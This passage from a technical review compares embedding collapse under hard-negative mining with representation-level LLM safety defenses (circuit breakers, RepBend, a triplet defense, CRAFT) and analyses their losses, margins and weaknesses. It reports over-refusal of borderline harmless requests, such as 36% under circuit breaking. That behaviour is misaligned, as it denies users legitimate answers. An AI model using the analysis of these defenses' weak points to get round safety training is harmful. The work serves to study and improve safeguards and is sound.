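For a hard triplet with S_ap = 0.5, S_an = 0.95 and S_pn = 0.5, setting α to 0.1 gives β = 0.061. By the formulas, the anchor-positive similarity rises to 0.590 and the anchor-negative similarity falls to 0.860, so each moves 0.090 in the right direction.

The three vectors no longer have length 1. The anchor's length is now 0.974, the positive's is 1.032 and the negative's is 0.942. Cosine similarity ignores length, so we divide each dot product by the lengths of its two vectors, which is equivalent to putting the points back on the sphere.

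| | Anchor and positive | Anchor and negative |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| After the step, before renormalizing | 0.590 | 0.860 |
| After renormalizing | 0.587 | 0.937 |
| Net change | +0.087 | −0.013 |

Renormalizing removes about 86% of the separation between anchor and negative but only 3% of the gain between anchor and positive. The step moves the negative against the anchor's direction. When the two vectors almost coincide, this mostly shortens the negative's vector instead of turning it, and renormalizing restores the length. At a similarity of 0.95, the angle between them is 18 degrees, and only 31% of the movement lies along the sphere's surface. The positive is 60 degrees from the anchor, so 87% of its movement lies along the surface.

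### Entanglement

This first effect only slows the separation, but the second can reverse it. A network computes all embeddings with the same weights, so changing the weights to move one image's embedding tends to move those of similar images in the same direction. If the anchor and the negative nearly coincide, a change that brings the anchor closer to the positive will probably bring the negative closer too.

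Xuan and colleagues called this entanglement and modelled it by letting part of each change spill over into the other:

total change in S_an = ΔS_an + p q ΔS_ap

total change in S_ap = ΔS_ap + p q ΔS_an

Here ΔS_an and ΔS_ap are the net changes from the table, p is the strength of entanglement, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and q is S_ap × S_an, which is large when all three points are close together. In the example, q is 0.475, so the total change in S_an is −0.0128 + 0.0413p. This becomes positive once p exceeds about 0.31, and a step meant to separate the negative from the anchor then brings them closer together. Their similarity rises by 0.008 at p = 0.5 and by 0.028 at p = 1. With very small steps the threshold is even lower, at about 0.24, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually large step.

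The negative is now closer to the anchor, so mining will select it again, and nothing in this model stops the process. The anchor's similarity to the positive (S_ap) and its similarity to the negative both approach 1. Since every image in the batch serves as an anchor, all the images end up at the same point. Training language models on pairs of very similar answers can cause a related problem called likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely along with the rejected one.

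The account is weakest on p, which Xuan and colleagues treated as a free parameter and did not measure in a real network. The formula for q is also a simplification, because it makes q small when the positive is far away, even though a nearby negative should still follow the anchor. The evidence for entanglement is therefore indirect. When they trained with the hardest negatives and plotted the triplets of a batch at steps 0, 4, 8 and 12, most hard triplets moved as the model predicted, with both similarities moving towards 1.

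Collapse also depended on the dataset. Training on the hardest negatives collapsed the embedding on CUB200, Cars196 and Hotels-50K (hotel photographs), but not on SOP or In-shop (clothing photographs). The three datasets where it collapsed had a high share of hard triplets at the start of training. Each batch contained two images per class, so in a batch of 128 an anchor had one positive and 126 possible negatives. If images of the same class vary a lot and different classes look alike, at least one of those 126 will probably be closer to the anchor than the positive is. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet makes this more likely, because it gives all bird photographs roughly similar embeddings.

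### A repair that drops the pull on the positive

If the pull towards the positive drags the negative along, removing the pull should help. Xuan and colleagues changed the loss only for triplets in the wrong order:

L = λ S_an if S_an > S_ap, and the original loss otherwise

They set λ to 1. For a hard triplet, the new loss pushes the negative away without acting on the positive. In the worked example, one step of the same size lowers S_an by 0.024 and S_ap slightly, by 0.003. S_ap no longer rises and pulls S_an up with it, so S_an falls at every value of p.

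With this change, training on the hardest negatives no longer collapsed, and it did better than semi-hard mining on all five datasets.

| Dataset | Semi-hard mining | Hardest negatives, repaired loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 56.7 | 57.7 | +1.0 |
| Cars196 | 67.9 | 73.4 | +5.5 |
| SOP | 81.0 | 81.9 | +0.9 |
| In-shop | 90.6 | 90.9 | +0.3 |
| Hotels-50K | 18.8 | 29.2 | +10.5 |

*Recall@1 in percent, from Xuan and colleagues. For Hotels-50K, the task is to recognize the individual hotel.*

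These figures have no confidence intervals. Results on CUB200 vary enough between runs of the same method that the differences of a point or less may be noise. The gains on Cars196 and Hotels-50K are too large to be noise. Hotels-50K also had the most hard triplets left late in training, so a method that uses them should help most on that dataset.

The repair's success doesn't show which explanation of collapse is right, because dropping the pull on the positive would also remove the imbalance between strong pulls and weak pushes that Wu and colleagues described.

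### Training successfully on the hardest examples in each batch

Three years before this repair, Hermans, Beyer and Leibe trained on hard negatives with an ordinary triplet loss and got excellent results (*In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, 2017). Their task was to recognize the same person in images from different cameras. Their method, batch hard, matched each image in a batch with the farthest positive and the closest negative in that batch. They compared it with random triplets and with offline hard mining, which periodically embeds a large part of the dataset and picks hard triplets from it.

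| Choice of triplets | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.80 | 41.71 | 43.51 | 43.61 |
| Offline hard mining | 16.6 (stuck) | 61.40 | 32.0 (stuck) | 41.45 |
| Batch hard | 65.09 | 65.27 | 65.12 | 63.78 |

*Mean average precision in percent on 150 people held out for validation, from Hermans and colleagues.*

Batch hard worked at every margin. Offline mining nearly matched it once, got stuck twice, and did no better than random triplets at a margin of 1.0. Hermans and colleagues attributed the difference to how many images each method searched. A batch held four images each of 32 people, so every anchor had 124 possible negatives. The hardest of those is usually only moderately hard compared with the hardest in a dataset of half a million images. Searching the full dataset would also keep returning outliers, such as frames in which the automatic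 tracker had followed the wrong person.

"Hardest negative" means different things in different papers. It was the hardest among roughly 1,800 images in FaceNet and among about 120 in the work of Hermans and colleagues.

They also departed from FaceNet by using plain distances instead of squared ones and by not forcing embeddings to have length 1. They had noticed in early experiments that squared distances made collapse more likely, though they ran no side-by-side comparison. Without the length constraint, no renormalizing cancelled the push. These differences make it harder to credit the small batch alone.

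### Signs of collapse during training

Hermans and colleagues published training logs that show how a collapse develops. In a normal run, the embeddings first contract towards their common centre, then move past one another to join their own classes, and finally the classes spread apart. A collapsing run gets stuck in the crowded middle phase. Hermans and colleagues attribute this to a margin that is too large for the initial spread of the embeddings, but their results don't follow a simple pattern, since offline mining got stuck at margins of 0.1 and 0.5 but worked at 0.2.

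The loss curve is a poor indicator of collapse. Under hard mining, the loss can stay flat even while the network is improving, because mining replaces each solved case with a new hard one. But if all embeddings coincide, d_ap and d_an are both zero and the triplet loss equals the margin, so a loss that settles at 0.2 when the margin is 0.2 is suspicious.

Hermans and colleagues recommended watching three other quantities in each batch: the share of triplets that still produce a loss, the lengths of the embeddings, and the distances between all pairs. They found the distances most informative. In a collapse, even the largest distance shrinks towards zero, while nearly every triplet still produces a loss. The lengths help only if the network can change them. If a final layer sets every length to 1, someone who watches only the lengths can miss a slow collapse.

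### Batch size and embedding dimension

Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) argued in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* that the size of the batch relative to the number of embedding dimensions explains why FaceNet collapsed when batch hard did not.

An arrangement of points is separated if no image is closer to an image of another class than to any image of its own. Xu and colleagues proved that reducing the triplet loss on the hardest triplet is equivalent, within a constant factor, to reducing the distance from the network's current arrangement to the nearest separated one. They measured that distance by the points that have to move farthest. With a few points in many dimensions, the nearest separated arrangement is usually one in which the classes have moved apart. With many points in few dimensions, squeezing everything into a small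 region may take less movement, and training then moves the points toward collapse. They illustrated this with 20 points in two dimensions.

The version that Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, added a bound:

final diameter ≥ initial diameter − c × initial triplet loss

The diameter is the largest distance between any two embeddings, and c is a constant. A larger batch contains harder triplets, which raises the initial loss and weakens the guarantee. More dimensions should increase the initial diameter and so strengthen the guarantee. The guarantee is only a lower bound, so it can rule out a collapse but can't show that one will happen.

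Xu and colleagues tested both predictions on Market-1501, a standard person re-identification dataset. They first kept embeddings at 128 numbers and tried 20 kinds of batch, from 4 to 576 images, repeating each run three times. The diameter shrank as batches grew, and the largest batches showed signs of collapse. They then kept batches at 32 images and varied the embedding from 4 to 1,024 numbers. Collapse was more likely in the small embeddings. These are the most direct experiments on the conditions for collapse, because each varied only the batch or the embedding size.

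The 2022 preprint cites several earlier successes and failures but gives both sizes for only two of them, FaceNet and the smaller batches used by Hermans and colleagues. Other published runs let us check slightly more cases.

| Training run | Images per batch | Embedding size | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroff and colleagues | about 1,800 | 128 | 14 | Collapse |
| Xuan and colleagues, CUB200 and Cars196 | 128 | 64 | 2 | Collapse |
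| Xuan and colleagues, Hotels-50K | 512 | 256 | 2 | Collapse |
| Xuan and colleagues, SOP and In-shop | 512 | 512 | 1 | No collapse |
| Hermans and colleagues, batch hard, new network | 128 | 128 | 1 | No collapse |
| Hermans and colleagues, batch hard, pretrained network | 72 | 128 | 0.6 | No collapse |
| Hermans and colleagues, offline hard mining | about 126 | 128 | 1 | Stuck at two margins |

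*For Xuan and colleagues, the embedding sizes are those listed for the semi-hard and repaired versions. For FaceNet, the batch size is the one used in most experiments.*

All six batch-mined rows fit the prediction, with the dividing line at a ratio of batch size to embedding dimension somewhere between 1 and 2. The fit is better than expected, because the preprint predicted collapse only when the batch size is much larger than the embedding dimension. But the three datasets with a ratio of 2 are also the three that began with many hard triplets, so the share of hard triplets explains those rows equally well.

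Offline mining got stuck at two margins even though it used the same batch and embedding sizes as batch hard, so those sizes alone don't explain the failure. Most likely, the number of images searched matters, and batch size matters because it usually sets that number. That would also explain why large batches aren't always harmful. Berton and colleagues found that embedding losses improved with batches of several hundred images.

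A more basic objection is that the preprint assumed a margin of zero, as did the two Market-1501 experiments. With no margin, a fully collapsed network has a triplet loss of zero, so collapse is a perfect solution to the training task. With FaceNet's margin of 0.2, a collapsed network still has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet, so a run that collapses has failed to minimize the loss. The theory may still describe the early steps of a run with this margin, but its experiments tested a setting in which collapse is easier.

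The number of dimensions can matter for another reason. *Provable Accuracy Collapse of Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo) proves that accuracy drops suddenly when an embedding has far fewer dimensions than the similarities in the data require. The embedding then has too few dimensions to satisfy all the triplets, even if its points do not coincide.

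### Mislabelled hard negatives

Some hard negatives are hard because their labels are wrong. If an annotator labels a photograph of one person with another person's name, a good network will still place it close to the first person's other photographs, and mining will select it as a hard negative. Training then pushes apart two images of the same person. Schroff and colleagues expected mislabelled and poor-quality images to dominate if they searched the whole dataset for the hardest examples, and Hermans and colleagues found labelling mistakes in both of their main datasets.

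The best recent evidence on these false negatives comes from text retrieval, where the anchor is a search query and the positive is a passage that answers it. Annotators usually mark only one or two passages per query, so many unmarked passages are also correct. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives in widely used training data and GPT-4o to check what it found. The paper reports that up to 56% of training examples in MS MARCO, the largest dataset, are affected, although the counts in its own table give 67%. The counts give 33% for Natural Questions and only 3% for a dataset of scientific papers.

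They then retrained two retrieval models on corrected data and tested them on 16 datasets. The score measures how well a model ranks its top ten results, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | E5 (base) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| False negatives removed | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| False negatives relabelled as positives | 51.5 | 51.8 |

Removing the false negatives made almost no difference. Most of the gain came from using them as additional positives, which suggests that training on them as negatives had done little damage. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, lists a larger effect for Natural Questions, where mitigating false negatives raised a score from 81.9 to 84.1. Neither result involves a collapse. In MS MARCO, each query had 25 hard negatives on average, and 58% of affected examples had only one false negative,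 so the correct negatives outnumbered it. A method that trains on only the closest negative would lack this protection, because a passage that answers the query is likely to be the closest. The risk in that case, as *ARHN* (2026) describes it, is that repeatedly sampling mislabelled passages produces conflicting gradients and less stable training.

Developers of retrieval models now commonly avoid the hardest negatives for this reason. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) accepts a negative only if its similarity to the query is less than 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76. This is close to semi-hard mining, but a negative must be clearly less similar than the positive, whereas FaceNet's rule also admitted near-ties. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish retrieval model, takes seven negatives per query from the 100 closest passages but skips the first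 ten and any with a similarity above 0.95. Thakur and colleagues object that percentage limits treat all queries alike, so they will discard some useful negatives and keep some false ones.

Another precaution is to hold part of the model fixed. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) describes a model that embeds text and other media in one space, with the text side never updated during training. The text embeddings therefore can't drift together, even if those of other media do. The design is meant to guard against collapse, and entanglement suggests why it might, since a fixed embedding can't move when its neighbours do.

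### Conditions for collapse

Hard negatives can also prevent dimensional collapse, a milder failure in which the embeddings vary along only a few of the available directions. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, found that ordinary contrastive training of randomly initialized networks ended in dimensional collapse. They avoided it by training on moderately hard negatives, rather than the single hardest one, and limiting the length of the embeddings. One of their methods samples negatives with weights proportional to exp(βS), where S is the similarity to the anchor and β sets the hardness. At β = 5, a negative with a similarity of 0.95 is sampled about nine times as often as one at 0.5. The Multi-Similarity miner from the equal-tuning comparison helped on two datasets, hurt on one, and did not collapse on any. It also keeps many pairs per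 anchor.

Collapse can also happen without hard negatives. Martzloff, Posocco and Ferré (2023), in *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse*, produced it with randomly chosen negatives. They set the margin above the largest distance the embedding space allowed, so the loss could never reach zero, and used positives almost identical to their anchors. The pull between anchors and positives was therefore negligible, and the constant push away from negatives drove the points into a few tight clusters at the corners of the space. These were small experiments on tables of personal data with three-dimensional embeddings, but they show that too much push can also be harmful.

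Hardness alone is therefore a poor predictor of collapse. Collapse is most likely when training uses only the closest negative from a large pool, many negatives start out closer to the anchor than the positive is, and the loss keeps pulling on the positive in those cases. A small embedding and squared distances probably add to the risk. The evidence is strongest for pool size and embedding size, because Xu and colleagues varied batch size and dimension directly, though only without a margin. The evidence is weaker for entanglement, whose strength nobody seems to have measured. The triplet defense can generate its hard negatives with a second network, so batch size may not limit how hard they become.

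## What the defense losses share with metric learning losses

The triplet defense combines a triplet loss with generated hard negatives, which can lead to collapse in metric learning. But all three defenses also compare the model being trained with a frozen copy of itself, which metric learning losses don't do, and this makes total collapse unlikely. A partial failure is more plausible, in which harmless requests that resemble harmful ones lose their normal hidden states. This argument comes mostly from the loss formulas, because few experiments test it.

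### The three losses

Fine-tuning starts with two identical copies of a language model, then trains one and keeps the other frozen. For a harmless text, let b be the frozen copy's hidden state and b′ the trained copy's. For a harmful text, usually a harmful request with an answer that complies, let h and h′ be the corresponding states. ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two states, and cos(x, y) is their cosine similarity. As before, brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. Each method averages its loss over a batch.

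The circuit-breaker loss of Zou and colleagues is

L = w_h [cos(h, h′)]+ + w_b ‖b − b′‖

The first term pushes the new harmful state away from its old direction. It reaches zero when the two are at right angles, and the brackets prevent training from turning the state any further. The second term pulls the harmless state back to where it was. The weights change during training:

w_h = a (1 − t/2T) and w_b = a t/2T

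Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and a is a constant. At the start, w_h is a and w_b is zero, and by the end both are a/2. The loss therefore protects harmless states least at the start, when the harmful ones begin to move.

Yousefpour and colleagues use four terms in RepBend:

L = ½ ‖b − b′‖ − α ‖h − h′‖ − β S + γ KL

The first term holds harmless states in place, and the second rewards any distance between the new harmful state and the old one. S is the average pairwise cosine similarity among a set of new states on harmful requests, so the third term draws these states toward a common direction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two copies' next-token probabilities differ on safe text. The weights were α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3.

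The set used to compute S contains refusals as well as harmful answers. RepBend also treats refusals as safe texts and keeps their states nearly fixed, so the harmful states can cluster around them.

In the triplet defense, Simko and colleagues replace the separate pushes and pulls with two triplet losses:

L = α [d(b, b′) − d(b′, c) + m_b]+ + β [d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m_h]+ + γ KL

Here c is the average of the new harmful states in the batch, and m_b and m_h are margins. The distance d is a weighted sum of straight-line distance and cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. The weights were α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.9. One equation in the paper has a harmful state where b′ should be in d(b′, c), but the training algorithm uses the version above.

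In metric learning terms, the two triplets are:

| Triplet | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | b′, moves | b, frozen | c, moves |
| Harmful | h′, moves | c, moves | h, frozen |

The two triplets treat the harmful average in opposite ways: b′ moves away from it and h′ moves towards it.

### Circuit breaking as a 2006-style contrastive loss

Simko and colleagues arrived at the triplet loss by reading circuit breaking as an early contrastive loss, published by Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun in 2006. They write that loss as

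L = (1 − Y) ½ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² + Y ½ [m − d(x₁, x₂)]+

where Y is 0 for a pair that should be close and 1 for a pair that should be far apart. Now take x₁ from the frozen copy and x₂ from the trained copy, for the same text. Set Y to 1 if the text is harmful, use cosine distance for d, and set the margin m to 1. For harmful text, the bracket becomes

[1 − (1 − cos(h, h′))]+ = [cos(h, h′)]+

which is the circuit-breaker push. For harmless text, the loss is half the squared distance between b and b′, which is the pull. Apart from the weights, this is circuit breaking as Simko and colleagues write it.

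The algorithm that Zou and colleagues published differs slightly because it uses the unsquared distance, so it pulls equally hard however near a state is to its old position. The 2006 paper also squared the bracket in the push term. These differences can affect training, but they don't undermine the comparison.

A more important difference is that metric learning compares two inputs to one network, such as two photographs of robins, while circuit breaking compares how two networks represent the same input. The circuit-breaker loss only specifies which states should stay the same and which should change. It never compares a harmful text with a harmless one, so it doesn't directly teach the model a distance between them.

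Simko and colleagues then treat both older defenses, circuit breakers and RepBend, as special cases of theirs. To get the circuit-breaker loss, they set d(b′, c) and d(h′, c) to zero, which removes the harmful average, and choose suitable distances and margins. The KL term must also be dropped. To get RepBend, they set only d(b′, c) to zero and choose a margin m_h so large that the bracket is always positive. The bracket then has no effect, and the loss can fall without limit as h′ moves away from h.

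The RepBend case is looser than the word "special" suggests. If μ is the average of n harmful states after scaling each to length 1, the average similarity between pairs is

S = (n ‖μ‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

while the average cosine distance from the states to μ is 1 − ‖μ‖. S rises whenever that distance falls, so both quantities favour the same arrangements, but they pull with different strengths. Two signs in the published proof are also reversed, and the proof leaves out the refusals that RepBend includes in S. The family resemblance holds up, but the losses are not identical.

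A more general loss isn't necessarily a better one. The triplet defense lets its user choose four distances, two margins, two reference points and three weights, which gives more room to find good settings but also takes more tuning. In the comparison that tuned all losses equally, the triplet loss did worse than the contrastive loss despite its theoretical advantage.

### Total collapse and intended collapse

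In FaceNet, total collapse would give a loss of only 0.2 per triplet, which is the margin. The loss would be far higher for a defense. Every harmless state would move from its old position, and the circuit-breaker and RepBend losses include a term that grows with the distance harmless states move. Identical states in the last layer would also give identical next-token probabilities after every text, so the KL terms in RepBend and the triplet defense would be very large. Circuit breakers have no KL term, so only the distance term would penalize collapse.

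The frozen copy also breaks the feedback loop of entanglement, in which a very hard negative moves with the anchor. In the harmful triplet, the negative is h, which stays fixed because it comes from the frozen copy. This matters because the two copies are identical before training, so h′ starts at distance zero from its negative and every harmful triplet starts out as hard as possible.

Another difficulty with hard negatives also affects the defense losses. The strength of the cosine push is proportional to the sine of the angle between h and h′. At 18 degrees it is 31% of its maximum, for the same geometric reason that renormalizing cancelled most of the push in the metric learning example. At zero degrees, where circuit breaking begins, there is no push. Training evidently starts anyway, presumably because rounding errors turn the state slightly and the push then grows. The weak initial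 push could slow the start of training but wouldn't cause a collapse.

The harmful states are a different matter, because RepBend and the triplet defense are meant to bring them together. The triplet formula even favours exact collapse. By the triangle inequality, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) can't be lower than −d(c, h), and it reaches that value when h′ is at c. A single harmful state could also lie beyond c, as seen from its old position, without raising the loss. But once the group has moved well away, the states can't all lie beyond their own average in roughly the same direction. For a given c, the loss is then lowest when they all coincide. (This is exact for straight-line distance, and the cosine part changes it only slightly.)

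Simko and colleagues want this because a model with one state for all harmful requests can't give detailed answers to any of them. It should instead give a uniform reply, such as a refusal. However, their loss doesn't specify that the shared state should produce a refusal rather than gibberish. RepBend is guided by the refusals in S, but Yousefpour and colleagues still found garbled output on 3 of 320 harmful prompts with Llama-3-8B. They expected more on Mistral-7B, which needed heavier changes.

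### Harmless requests near harmful ones

Entanglement can still cause damage in the harmless part of the loss. The same weights produce the states b′ and h′, so a change that moves h′ will tend to move b′ too if the two texts are similar. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how methamphetamine harms the body, which is harmless but shares much of its content with harmful requests.

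Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and circuit breaking rotates the hidden state of a harmful request by 90 degrees. The hidden state of a borderline question rotates half as far, while that of a question about a recipe doesn't move because it is too different from the harmful request's.

| Text | Old state | New state | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (5, 0) | (0, −5) | 7.1 |
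| Borderline harmless question | (4.8, 1.4) | (2.3, −1.1) | 3.5 |
| Recipe question | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 0 |

The borderline question has turned by 42 degrees, and the model may no longer answer it properly, but the loss barely increases. If one in 20 harmless training texts is borderline and the rest are like the recipe question, the average distance moved is 3.5/20, or about 0.18, compared with 9.9 in a total collapse where every text is at (0, −5). The term that heavily penalizes total collapse therefore does little to prevent this partial failure.

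With RepBend's weights, moving the harmful state by one unit lowers the loss by 0.5. If that also moves one harmless text in 20 by half a unit, the loss rises by ½ × ½ × 1/20, or 0.0125, so the decrease is 40 times the increase. The KL term adds to the increase, but it is also averaged over safe text. Moving the harmful state alone would lower the loss further, so the harmless text should move less if the network learns to tell the two texts apart, though RepBend trains it for only a few hundred steps.

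The triplet defense has a term for this problem, d(b′, c), which rewards distance between harmless states and the harmful average. In the example, c is at (0, −5). Using straight-line distance only, d(b, b′) − d(b′, c) is 0 − 8 = −8 if the borderline question stays at its original position and 3.5 − 4.5 = −1 if it moves as in the table. The penalty for being dragged is therefore about 7, compared with 3.5 from the holding term d(b, b′) alone. By the triangle inequality, adding the d(b′, c) term can at most double the penalty.

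The triplet term also doesn't penalize movement directly away from c. If the borderline question moves 4 units in that direction, to (7.2, 4.6), it is 4 from its original position and 12 from c, and 4 − 12 is again −8. Only the KL term resists this movement.

The choice of harmless texts may matter more than the separation term. Simko and colleagues took theirs from UltraChat, which contains general conversations about topics such as art and history, so the separation term was applied mostly to texts that were probably already far from the harmful ones. Zou and colleagues also used UltraChat but added XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Yousefpour and colleagues included harmless requests from a safety dataset. Simko and colleagues did not test over-refusal, where a benefit from the separation term would be most likely to appear.

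The most direct evidence for partial failure comes from Lu and colleagues. They plotted hidden states after circuit breaking and found some borderline harmless texts mixed in with the harmful ones. They then added a third term to the circuit-breaker loss:

L_sep = [cos(r′, b)]+

Here r′ is the new state on a refusal, and b is the old state on a borderline harmless text. The term pushes refusal states away from borderline ones, because circuit breaking tends to send harmful states towards refusals. Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate on one test was 8% with this term, the same as before any defense training, and 36% with circuit breaking alone.

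This supports the prediction but doesn't establish what causes the mixing. Lu and colleagues found similar mixing after ordinary training on refusals and after preference training, neither of which uses a loss on hidden states, so entanglement in any kind of safety training could explain it equally well. Yousefpour and colleagues found that RepBend increased the average distance between harmful and harmless states in later layers, although its loss has no separation term. This is consistent with the mixing because average distances can grow while borderline texts stay mixed.

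### Generated hard negatives in the triplet defense

In the optional version of the triplet defense, a small added network alters about 30% of the harmful states during training so that they resemble harmless ones. The network keeps training alongside the model, so its examples should remain difficult.

The name "hard negatives" is slightly misleading, because an altered state is never a negative by itself. It is the anchor in the harmful triplet, and it affects the negative in the harmless triplet only through the average c. Suppose an altered state is 2 units from a harmless state and the ordinary harmful states are 10 units away in the same direction. With the 30/70 mix, c is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 units away. A metric learning method that used only the hardest negative would push the harmless state away from the altered state at 2 units, where noise affects the direction most. Averaging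 makes the negative more distant and more stable.

The triplet defense uses whatever altered states the added network produces, along with a majority of ordinary ones, rather than picking out the hardest examples as the mining methods of Hermans and colleagues do. This is a good reason to expect less instability than from training on only the hardest examples. But Simko and colleagues did not report how close the altered states come to harmless ones, or compare different shares of altered states, so 30% may not be the best or safest choice.

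Altered states could also carry wrong labels. The label "harmful" is assigned to the text, so it stays the same when the added network changes the state. If the network changed a state too much, the result might be a state that the model normally uses for harmless text, and training would then push the model away from its own normal behaviour. Simko and colleagues train the added network so that harmful answers remain likely, which offers some protection because an altered state that still leads to a harmful answer is correctly labelled, even if it resembles a harmless one.

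A less obvious labelling problem affects all three defenses. A harmful answer contains many tokens that are just as likely to appear in a harmless one, such as "the" or "first", and a loss on the whole answer treats their hidden states as harmful too. In text retrieval, mislabelled negatives did little damage when correct negatives outnumbered them. The 70% of ordinary states may similarly limit the damage from bad alterations, but they include the states of common words too. These are inferences, since none of the three papers measures label errors in hidden states.

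### RepBend's unbounded push

The circuit-breaker loss can't fall below zero, but RepBend's can fall without limit. With α at 0.5, a harmful state that has moved 10 units contributes −5 to the loss, and one that has moved 1,000 units contributes −500. The gradient pushing the state away is equally strong at both distances. The term that gathers harmful states contributes only between −0.1 and 0.1, so it can't stop the movement, and the terms for harmless text counteract it only if it impairs the model on harmless text.

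RepBend can also lower its loss by making a harmful state longer without changing its direction. If a state moves from (5, 0) to (15, 0), for example, the distance term rewards a move of 10 units. The models in these experiments rescale hidden states to a standard length before each block of the network, so the added length may have little effect on the answer. The circuit-breaker loss does not reward such a change because cosine similarity ignores length.

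The number of training steps therefore has to act as the limit. Yousefpour and colleagues tried 150, 300, 450 and 600 steps, and chose 300 for Mistral-7B and 450 for Llama-3-8B. They acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the loss weights. Removing the KL term increased over-refusal, but giving it a large weight let more harmful requests succeed. The weight on the gathering term mattered less, as long as it wasn't zero. Simko and colleagues say RepBend is hard to train because its distances are unbounded, and present their margins as the solution.

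### Margins of 500 and 1,500

Simko and colleagues set the margins m_b and m_h to 500 and 1,500, compared with the usual 0.1 or 0.2 for embeddings of length 1. Larger margins can make sense because hidden states do not have length 1, but these are so large that training may never reach them.

By the triangle inequality, d(h′, h) can exceed d(h′, c) by at most d(c, h). The harmful loss can therefore reach zero only if the harmful average c ends up at least 1,500 from the old harmful state h. For the same reason, the harmless loss can reach zero only if c is at least 500 from the old harmless state. Moving the harmless state itself doesn't change this requirement. The cosine part of the distance never exceeds 2, so it can shift these thresholds only slightly.

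Both margins thus set how far the harmful average has to move. If it moves 1,500 away from the old harmful states, and the old harmless states are within 1,000 of the old harmful ones, it is also more than 500 away from the harmless states. The smaller margin would then add no separate requirement.

Measurements by Luo and colleagues give a rough sense of scale. The average hidden states of safe and unsafe reasoning were 8.1 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.8 apart in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A margin of 1,500 is about 185 times the first distance. The comparison is loose because Simko and colleagues used different models, individual states can be much farther apart than averages, and training can move states beyond their normal range. Still, a single hidden state would have to move very far to satisfy that margin.

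How far each hidden state must move to reach a distance of 1,500 depends on how the method combines distances. The defense uses 12 layers, each with one hidden state per token, so a 400-token text has 4,800 states. If the method joins them into one long vector before measuring distance, a shift of about 22 units in each state is enough, because 22 × √4,800 is about 1,520. If it measures each state separately, every state has to move by the full 1,500. The paper doesn't specify which calculation the method uses. It reports only ratios of distances, so it doesn't show whether training reached either margin.

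If training never reaches the margin, the margin's size makes no difference. The bracket stays positive, so a margin of 1,500 gives the same gradient as one of 15,000. Every example keeps contributing its full gradient, whereas solved triplets in metric learning drop out. The triplet defense would then have the same unbounded push as RepBend, again limited only by the number of training steps. Simko and colleagues rely on this in their proof, where they recover RepBend by assuming that the margin is too large to reach.

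They argue that margins allow the number of training steps to be chosen freely. Their training ran for 1,100 steps, more than twice as long as RepBend's on Llama-3-8B, and general capability hardly changed. The margins may have preserved capability by stopping the push, but the KL term may also have protected the model, since its weight was 0.9 compared with 0.3 in RepBend. The share of triplets that still produce a loss at the end of training, which Hermans and colleagues recommended tracking, would distinguish the two explanations.

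The large scale also affects the mixed distance. Simko and colleagues describe their mixture as balanced, but turning a state by 90 degrees adds only 1 to the cosine distance, while the margins are in the hundreds. With equal weights, straight-line distance will dominate, and lengthening a state will lower the loss much as it does in RepBend.

### How two methods from 2026 compare

CRAFT, the method of Luo and colleagues, is closer to ordinary metric learning. It converts the hidden state at the end of a train of thought into a vector z of length 1 and compares it with average vectors for safe and unsafe reasoning, u_safe and u_unsafe. The main part of its contrastive loss is

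L = [η − z·u_safe + z·u_unsafe]+

where η is the margin and the dots denote dot products, which equal cosine similarities when the vectors have length 1. The difference between the two similarities can't exceed 2, so a margin above 2 would be unreachable. As printed, the formula draws every train of thought towards the safe average, although the text describes unsafe ones as gathering around their own.

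This loss has no frozen copy to hold harmless states in place, and moving all reasoning to a single safe point could fully satisfy the formula above. Another term counters this collapse by treating every other train of thought in the batch as a negative. When Luo and colleagues removed the whole contrastive stage, the average harmfulness score on the Qwen3 model rose from 0.099 to 0.423. But two of the three rewards in their later reinforcement learning depend on that stage, so the result doesn't show how much the contrastive loss contributes by itself.

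*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the partial failure more directly. It adapts Circle loss, a metric learning loss, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. A pair from different groups with similarity s gets the weight [s − O]+, where O is a threshold. If O were 0.2, a pair at 0.9 would count seven times as much as a pair at 0.3. The method also stores equal numbers of past states from both groups, so borderline harmless texts are no longer a small minority. It thus restores the direct comparison of different inputs and the extra weight on hard pairs, both of which circuit breakers lack.

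| | Metric learning triplet loss | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet defense | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Different inputs, one network | Same input, two copies | Same input, two copies | Same input, two copies; also the harmful average | Each input with class averages |
| Frozen reference | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gathers harmful states | Gathers each class | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as described |
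| Separates harmful from harmless | Separates all classes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where the push stops | At the margin | At right angles | No limit | At the margins, if training reaches them | At the margin |
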